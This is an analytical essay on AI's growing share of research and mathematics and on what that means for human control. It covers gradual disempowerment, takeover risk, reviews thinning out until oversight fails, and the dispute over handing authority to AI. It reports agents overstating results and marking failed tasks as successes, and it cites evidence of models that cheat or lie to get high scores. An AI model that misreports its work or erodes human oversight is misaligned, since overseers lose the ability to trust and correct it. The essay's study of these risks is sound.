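| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The work does not seem to be divided into clerical tasks for computers and thinking for people. The agents do better at analysis than at launching a training run, even though launching a run sounds more mechanical. People still write most of the code for serving models, which is among the most technical jobs in the list.

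These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't measure the computer's share of OpenAI's research. The success rate may rise because researchers have learned what agents are good at and hand over easier tasks, or fall because they have come to trust agents with harder ones. OpenAI acknowledged that such changes could explain part of the improvement. The percentages still give a rough idea of the marginal human contribution on the delegated tasks. If researchers and agents together eventually finish all the two-to-four-hour tasks, 54 in every 100 still need a person, down from 77 in March.

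The success rates in an earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), understate how much human help the tasks needed. The report counted a task as successful even if a researcher had intervened. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had at least one such intervention.

### Hours, colleagues and ideas

Measured by hours of work, computers already do most of the research at OpenAI. Between May and October, the agents' daily running time per researcher rose from 4 hours to about 46. If each researcher also works eight hours a day, the computers' share of the hours rose from 33 to 85 per cent. But an agent can run for hours on something that turns out to be useless. Agents are also expensive. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

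Another measure is how many colleagues researchers would trade for the agents. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was that a team would give up 40 per cent of its members to keep its agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes a smaller poll in which 27 of 28 researchers chose the newest internal model over a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Both questions were hypothetical, but in practice people are also asking each other for less help. Several teams at OpenAI held regular sessions for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble, and attendance fell so far in 2026 that, according to OpenAI, one team stopped holding them.

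Measured by the number of important ideas, computers' share of the work is still close to zero, but it has begun to rise. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. Researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers who worked on the initial stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on the later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

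Researchers may misremember who thought of what in a long conversation, and they have some reason to credit themselves. The idea that began to work after a suggestion from Codex presents the same difficulty as Lewontin's bricks and mortar, because it would be hard to say what fraction of a successful idea to credit to the change that made it succeed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let four METR researchers study its research from the inside for eleven weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.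 Most of AI's contribution came from researchers using it as an assistant. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part, but there were signs that they would soon matter more.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and even an accurate figure for one person's tasks would not apply to the whole company. By Amdahl's law, if AI made half of the company's work twelve times as fast and did not speed up the other half, the company would work only 1.8 times as fast overall.

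METR may also have overestimated AI's role. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam describes, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain much of it. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

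### Choosing experiments

Researchers often say that their remaining advantage is taste, a sense of which ideas are worth testing. Choosing a good experiment can save weeks of work, and Engelbart would have called that choice part of the executive work. Researchers at OpenAI think they still choose better than their agents do, though one admitted having no confidence that this advantage would last.

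*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, tested this ability directly on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each person or model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill could not affect the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each problem for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, used computing power in its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, a model would have matched the best experts less than four months before Opus 5.5 reached this result.

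This is strong evidence against the belief that choosing experiments needs human intuition. However, the experts were working on problems that someone else had set, and perhaps not on the ones they knew best. A researcher who has spent five years on one question may have a better sense of what to try next than an expert who first saw it that week. The problems also produced results fairly quickly, which could guide the next choice. Taste matters most when an idea will take a year and a lot of money to test, and nobody can run enough trials that long to compare people with models.

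METR has tried to measure models' judgement on tasks where no program can check the answer. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best test designs are improving, though. A year earlier, METR had rated the models' designs "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar".

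These results are compatible with *TasteVal*. Someone who picks the next experiment in a fixed problem can see how much closer it brings the answer. Designing a useful test of AI, however, requires first deciding what is worth knowing about AI, and its only judges are people, who may disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. If he is right, people could lose this advantage some time before anyone can show it.

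### Inventing methods

Computers have done worse at inventing something new. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models could find an AI training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

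Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Their results are hard to interpret because their training text already described the human method. An invention is useful for testing only until descriptions of it enter the models' training text. Epoch AI would therefore need new human inventions to repeat the test, and if people stop producing them, it will have nothing to compare the models with.

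METR reached a similar result by comparing costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. People spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

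METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. People would have needed roughly $3,750 to gain 1.5 per cent, so a model that spent its whole budget to do so cost more than people would have. With smaller budgets, the best models were cheaper than people. METR used the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which models and people cost the same, and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300.

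The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. A lack of originality may not hold models back for long. Most of people's ideas in the contest failed too, and someone who can easily test a thousand unoriginal ideas may find more improvements than someone with ten clever ones. The models in both tests are no longer the best available, so as evidence about late 2026, the tests support only the claim that people were recently much better than models at inventing training methods.

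### Judging whether a result is sound

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering for both, but the original authors rejected the resulting papers.

Two papers are a small sample, but similar failures appear in the other tests. In Epoch AI's experiment, the models overstated their achievements in their reports. In METR's contest, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to have made progress, but METR checked and found that the gains were random noise. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers told the company that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct.

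When an agent reports success on tasks it has failed, it leaves most of the checking to somebody else. Suppose an agent finishes 100 tasks and gets 80 right. If it marks the 20 failures as doubtful, a person has to check only those 20, which takes 10 hours at half an hour each. If it reports all 100 as successes, a person has to check every one to find the failures, which takes 50 hours. A small improvement in an agent's judgement of its own work could therefore save people more time than a large improvement in the work itself.

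For now, checking is probably the part of AI research that grows fastest as agents produce more. By mid-October, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were running sixteen agents at once, too many for them to read everything the agents write. Using other agents to look for errors may work well where errors leave clear signs, such as a failed test, but it works less well if the agents all miss the same errors. The human part of checking will shrink if models get better at detecting when their evidence is weak, and nothing in these tests suggests that they can't.

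### A proof about networks

Computers now do more of the mathematical work that people valued most. One example is a paper on minimum spanning trees that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on 23 November 2026. If a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins all the towns.

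Computers have long solved this problem quickly in practice. The open question was whether an algorithm could always find the answer in linear time, meaning in a number of steps proportional to the number of possible links. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan published an algorithm that takes linear time on average but relies on random choices. The new paper gives one that takes linear time without random choices, which computer scientists had sought for decades.

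The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Khanna, Putterman and Song described the main ideas of their proof as "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the proof. Even a year earlier, it would have seemed very unlikely that a computer would produce all the main ideas.

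How much the humans added is harder to work out. If the AI's argument was already correct, then so was the algorithm, and the human work didn't make it any faster. But without a check, nobody would have had a good reason to believe the proof, and it would have been worth much less.

Programs called proof checkers, such as Lean, can now do much of the work of verifying proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians, or more often an AI, must first write the proof in Lean's language, which takes much more detail than an ordinary paper. Once Lean accepts the proof, nobody needs to look for a false step. An AI can also use Lean by itself, trying proofs until one passes.

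The remaining human task is to make sure that Lean has checked the right theorem. For the algorithm above, a formal statement would have to define a network, a spanning tree and a single step of computation. If the definition of a step mistakenly allowed the algorithm to sort a million numbers at once, the theorem could be worthless even if its proof were flawless. A person might need an hour to read the statement and definitions, instead of weeks to read the proof. Mathematicians also reuse definitions that many others have already examined, so this task should shrink as well.

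The problem was already famous, so neither Khanna, Putterman and Song nor the AI had to find it. Tian and Narayanan rank settling a known question as the lowest level of contribution, however difficult the question. The mathematician Terence Tao records AI contributions to the hundreds of problems left by Paul Erdős, and separates solutions that AI found unaided from those it found with people. This is a better measure than a single count of solved problems, because only the unaided solutions show what computers can do alone. But Erdős had already chosen the problems, and a list of successes does not show how many attempts failed.

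### Understanding and credit

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the field's real goal of understanding.

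The number of solved problems used to be a good proxy for how much people had learned, because a mathematician who solved a hard problem almost always understood something new and could teach it to others. An AI can now produce a proof that no person has understood, so the proxy is no longer reliable.

If the goal is for people to understand, then understanding is a good candidate for work that is human by definition. A computer can translate a novel in a minute, but anyone who wants to have read it still has to read it. Similarly, an AI can make a proof easier to understand by simplifying it, drawing diagrams and answering questions, but someone still has to follow the explanation. Computers can more easily take over the simplifying and clarifying that Khanna, Putterman and Song did, because that work is explaining a proof to other people.

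The value of understanding protects less of human problem solving than the medallists might hope. The company laying cables needs a correct algorithm but doesn't need to understand why it is correct. Similarly, a patient wants a drug that works. Understanding may be the main purpose of mathematics, but in most other fields people want it largely because it helps them solve the next problem. If computers solve that problem too, people will no longer need understanding for that purpose, though they will still be curious.

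Authorship is another role that people might keep by definition, though this is disputed. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for people. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

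An author traditionally had the ideas and also answered for the mistakes. In the paper on spanning trees, GPT-6.2 Astra had the main ideas and three people answered for them. The Leiden rule makes sense if authorship is mainly about responsibility, since nobody can hold a program to account the way they can a colleague. But the rule is useless for measuring who solved the problem, because it would give the computer no credit even if every proof came from a computer and no person had changed a line.

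### Deciding what matters

OpenAI's September report divided AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text OpenAI's agents produced. OpenAI said that people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

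The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because a decision that commits a hundred people for a year may fit in one sentence. Even if agents made every important decision at OpenAI, planning could be a tiny fraction of what they wrote. OpenAI's own account of who decides is better evidence, though the company has an interest in giving that account because it is under pressure to show that it is in control.

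Deciding what to work on also involves two kinds of decision, one of which is about means. A laboratory that wants a model to make fewer errors has to guess whether better data or a new training method will help more. The laboratory can check whether the guess was right, so computers can learn to make such guesses, and *TasteVal* suggests that they are learning quickly. The only reason for people to make these decisions is that they are better at them for now.

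The other kind is about which goals to pursue. The original Boing Boing comment gave people a permanent role here by limiting itself to problems that are important to humans. Suppose a research institute can afford to work on either a disease that kills a few hundred children a year or one that gives millions of older people chronic pain. A computer can estimate each project's cost, its chance of success and the years of healthy life it would add. It might even predict better than a committee which project the public would choose after thinking it over. But that prediction is right only if people would choose that project, so the answer still depends on them even if nobody asks them.

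## What near-total computer problem solving would mean for human control

The symbiosis argument often comes up in discussions of catastrophic risk. When a machine goes wrong today, people solve the problem by finding the fault, cutting the power or building a better machine. If computers did all the problem solving, people would depend on some computers to keep the others in check. Good saw this difficulty in 1965. In a passage quoted in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

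Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, described a current version of the worry in three lectures in November 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes a path that begins with AI automating AI research and could soon lead to billions of agents better than the best people at almost everything. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

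His argument relies both on computers solving a growing share of problems and on evidence that training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. The growing share would not be enough by itself. Calculators do nearly all the world's arithmetic, but people don't fear them, because they have no aims of their own.

### Doing the work and deciding what work is done

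A computer share of 100 per cent in problem solving doesn't by itself mean that people have lost control, because the people who do the work aren't always the ones who control it. A railway's shareholders drive no trains and sell no tickets, but they can vote out the directors and so change where the trains run. A galley slave helps to move the ship but has no say in where it goes.

An observer can test whether people still contribute to the work by removing them and seeing whether the result gets worse. The test for control is to change what people want and see whether the result changes to match. If a company's shareholders decide they want a night service and the company starts one, they are in control, even though none of them has done any of the work.

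Shareholders' control of the railway depends on arrangements that computers might weaken. Shareholders can read the accounts, courts can punish directors who lie to them, and other people could run the railway instead. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, imagined a company without much of this protection. Its AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, make the goods and allocate the capital, all better than rivals whose human staff use AI. If people only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop directing it. If this happens throughout the economy, Ball thinks, the market may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, or more.

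The owners would still legally own everything. But deciding where to invest capital is one of the main ways owners exercise control, so owners who hand those decisions to an AI give up some of their control as well as the work. They could dismiss the AI, but that might not change much if every possible replacement is a similar AI.

People can also lose control while they still do plenty of the work. Suppose computers draw up plans for a power grid, and engineers spend 20 per cent of the total hours checking them. Five plans in every hundred have a serious fault, and the engineers find four of the five. As the plans become more complicated, the engineers spend just as long reading and signing them, but they can no longer follow them and find none of the faults. The computers' share of the hours is still 80 per cent, but a plan the engineers have approved is now as likely to be faulty as one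 they haven't checked.

Ball thinks AI developers are close to this position. He wrote in September 2026 that human experts had lost, or would soon lose, the ability to give robust assurances that the most advanced systems won't do dangerous and unpredictable things, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals people intended, may be beyond their control if it is vastly beyond their understanding. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

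People can sometimes keep control of a system without knowing how it works. Airline passengers can't follow what the autopilot is doing, but they know where they want to go and will notice if they land somewhere else. The danger is greater when people can't tell a good outcome from a bad one, or can tell only after it is too late to reverse the bad one.

### Gradual disempowerment

In most stories about losing control, an AI seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without any AI trying to take it:

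1. States, companies and other institutions need people to work, fight, pay taxes and buy things.
2. Because people can refuse, institutions have to take some account of what they want, even when nobody in charge cares about them.
3. AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including decision-making and companionship, and institutions have strong reasons to use it.
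4. A refusal then costs institutions less, so they have less reason to serve people.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. People without wages have less political influence, for example, and a state that doesn't need their taxes has less reason to protect their incomes. Eventually people can't reverse the change.

Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, applied similar reasoning to governments, which have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and taxpayers willing to fund them. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, and revenue from data centres could replace the taxes. A strike that halves wages costs a government 40 per cent of its revenue if taxes on wages supply 80 per cent of that revenue. If they supply only 5 per cent, it loses 2.5 per cent, which it could probably ignore.

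This leverage need not shrink in proportion to the human share of problem solving. In Aghion and colleagues' model of automation, people who do only 0.1 per cent of the tasks still earn half the income, and output would be zero without them, so they could halt the economy by refusing to work. The mechanism therefore depends on the marginal human contribution, which can stay high for a long time and then collapse when computers take over the last essential tasks. Disempowerment might be more sudden than the term "gradual disempowerment" suggests.

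Human–computer teams could start the drift away from human values. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the teams win because they are more efficient, but their work expresses different values from the work of people without AI, then important work drifts away from human values even though every team still includes a person. For example, a charity whose staff let an AI write its appeals might raise more money than its rivals but send appeals that none of the staff would have chosen. People are under pressure to work this way because a person with a computer beats a person without one, which is step 1 of the symbiosis argument.

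*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could lose their influence while remaining numerous, prosperous and formally in authority. Each decision to hand something over might be reasonable by itself. The loss would be permanent only if people also lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. For example, a government that hands tax assessment to an AI could still take it back if it keeps enough trained staff.

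### Objections to the mechanism

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepted that people would stop earning wages but doubted that they would all lose economic power. People own the capital, so if AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Davidson expected power to become concentrated in a small group instead. He guessed that everyone losing power despite AI being aligned is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This offers little reassurance to most people, who own little capital.

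Defenders of the paper reply that ownership means little unless the state enforces it, and that an institution can collect money in someone's name without giving that person control of it. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. The example has a weakness, because English kings lost their power through open conflict, including the execution of Charles I and the revolution that drove out James II, rather than through a quiet, gradual decline.

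Davidson also couldn't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power while truthful AI advisers were warning them. One answer is that each of them may gain by continuing, even if they would all be better off stopping. Davidson thinks such a small group could reach an agreement. But in late 2026 OpenAI complained that it was making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, which suggests that even a small group finds agreement difficult.

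He also hopes that people will see a slow problem coming and deal with it as it emerges, with help from AI. In a related criticism from sociology, Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies organise and resist. The expectation of advanced AI may also cause upheaval before the AI arrives, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

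In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Castro, 57 per cent of Americans already opposed building a data centre in their community. Jedlička is probably right that the change won't be smooth. But strikes, tax revolts and boycotts work only while somebody needs the people taking part. Resistance is therefore most effective early, when it is hardest to prove that there is a danger.

### How fast people would drop out

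How long people have to respond depends partly on whether their role in AI development ends gradually or suddenly. Good's intelligence explosion begins when a machine surpasses people at designing machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the final stage, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, might take days.

Tyler expected no sudden speed-up when people left the process. By then, machines would already be writing most of the code, so progress would be fast, and human reviews would be rare.

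Suppose each cycle of improvement takes 0.1 hours of machine time and 1 hour of human review. If people stop reviewing all at once, each cycle suddenly takes 0.1 hours instead of 1.1, which is 11 times faster. If people instead review fewer and fewer cycles, the same speedup happens in stages.

| Cycles that people review | Average time per cycle | Speed compared with reviewing every cycle |
|---|---|---|
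| All | 1.1 hours | 1 |
| One in two | 0.6 hours | 1.8 times |
| One in ten | 0.2 hours | 5.5 times |
| One in a hundred | 0.11 hours | 10 times |
| None | 0.1 hours | 11 times |

Once people review only one cycle in ten, ending the reviews doubles the speed. Once they review only one in a hundred, ending the reviews adds just 10 per cent. So Tyler's claim holds in this example, provided people cut the reviews gradually, but a company afraid of losing to a rival might drop them in a week.

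The table also assumes that the machines don't get faster. If machine time falls to 0.001 hours while people still review one cycle in ten, the average cycle takes 0.101 hours, nearly all of it review. Ending the reviews would then make cycles 101 times faster. By Amdahl's law, even rare reviews become the bottleneck once everything else is fast enough. For the transition to be smooth, people would have to cut reviews about as quickly as the machines sped up. In practice, a cycle also includes experiments, which can take days of computing whether or not anyone reviews them, so the gain from ending reviews could be much smaller.

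Less frequent reviews also weaken oversight. If reviewers spend an hour on every ten cycles instead of on each one, they have six minutes per cycle. Reviewing each cycle as carefully as before would save no time. If each cycle has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one between reviews is about 10 per cent with a review every ten cycles and 63 per cent with one every hundred. Although a gradual transition avoids a sudden jump in speed, people may still lose control little by little.

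Anthropic's experience fits Tyler's description so far. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that, in its filing to go public, the company said Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026 and that each version directly accelerates the development of the next. People handed over most of the coding without a sudden surge in progress. Christiano still expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He and Tyler could both be right, since most of the gain in the table comes before the last review ends.

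### The dispute of November 2026

A public quarrel began on 25 November 2026 over AI companies' views on whether people or AI should make decisions. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters reason that if an AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, withholding control from it would be foolish and perhaps wrong.

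Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to people. But he has also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

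Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Advocates of autocracy, he wrote, have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, but even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as saying that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

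Amodei distinguished governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favoured automating many tasks but wanted limits on some automation, particularly AI that builds its own successors without meaningful human supervision. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

His statements are easier to reconcile than the quarrel makes them seem. Someone can want an AI to drive every ambulance and still want voters to decide how many ambulances to pay for. But his distinction becomes harder to apply as tasks get larger. An AI that handled the whole task of reducing road deaths might set speed limits, redesign streets and decide who may drive.

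Other executives had already spoken out against handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept such a "handover". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said it was too much to ask people to lose all control over the future in return for a cure for cancer. Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", though he also supports using computers to amplify the human brain.

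Ball believes many people in the industry privately expect machines to replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said they expect this because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good.

Amodei complained that some of his rivals talked about human control without building anything different, and he had a point. The companies' public principles are so similar that it is hard to predict from them what each will do. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that no company has a stable plan for avoiding a handover, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety techniques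 improve. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants the government to require companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated. Such reports would at least show how far computers' share of the work had risen, but not whether the remaining people could still change the outcome.

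### Better results or the right to decide

People who want to keep a person involved often mix two reasons. One is that the person catches errors. The other is that the decision belongs to the person. The first reason disappears once the person no longer improves the result. In the medical trials, doctors added little to the diagnoses that AI made from written cases, so accuracy alone is a poor reason to keep them in that step. The second reason doesn't depend on accuracy. A patient can refuse a treatment even if the doctor and the computer both correctly predict that it would work.

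Ball's argument for human control is of the second kind. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* describes his view that people should keep running society because they built it, which he calls "human chauvinism". The article criticises him for saying too little about virtue or value to make that future attractive. Amodei reaches a similar conclusion through a comparison with autocracy, but bases it on legitimacy instead of history.

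Davidson is much less worried about handing over decisions. He compares leaving important decisions to people with leaving them to a ten-year-old, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to give control to a competent, well-aligned AI. Such an AI might increase people's effective control, because it would be better at getting them what they want. This is a strong argument for letting the AI do the work, but a weaker one for a handover that people can't undo, because they may change their minds about what they want, and an AI that was right about their wishes this year could be wrong in twenty years.

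The reason for keeping people involved should affect what they do. If they are there to improve results, they should review the cases where they catch the most errors, and stop when they no longer catch any. If they are there to decide, they can leave nearly all the work to computers, but they need to understand the choices and be able to reverse them. A city council could let an AI design its bus network and still be in control if it can compare the proposed routes, reject them, and restore the old ones a year later. Having a councillor check the AI's arithmetic would not give the council more control.
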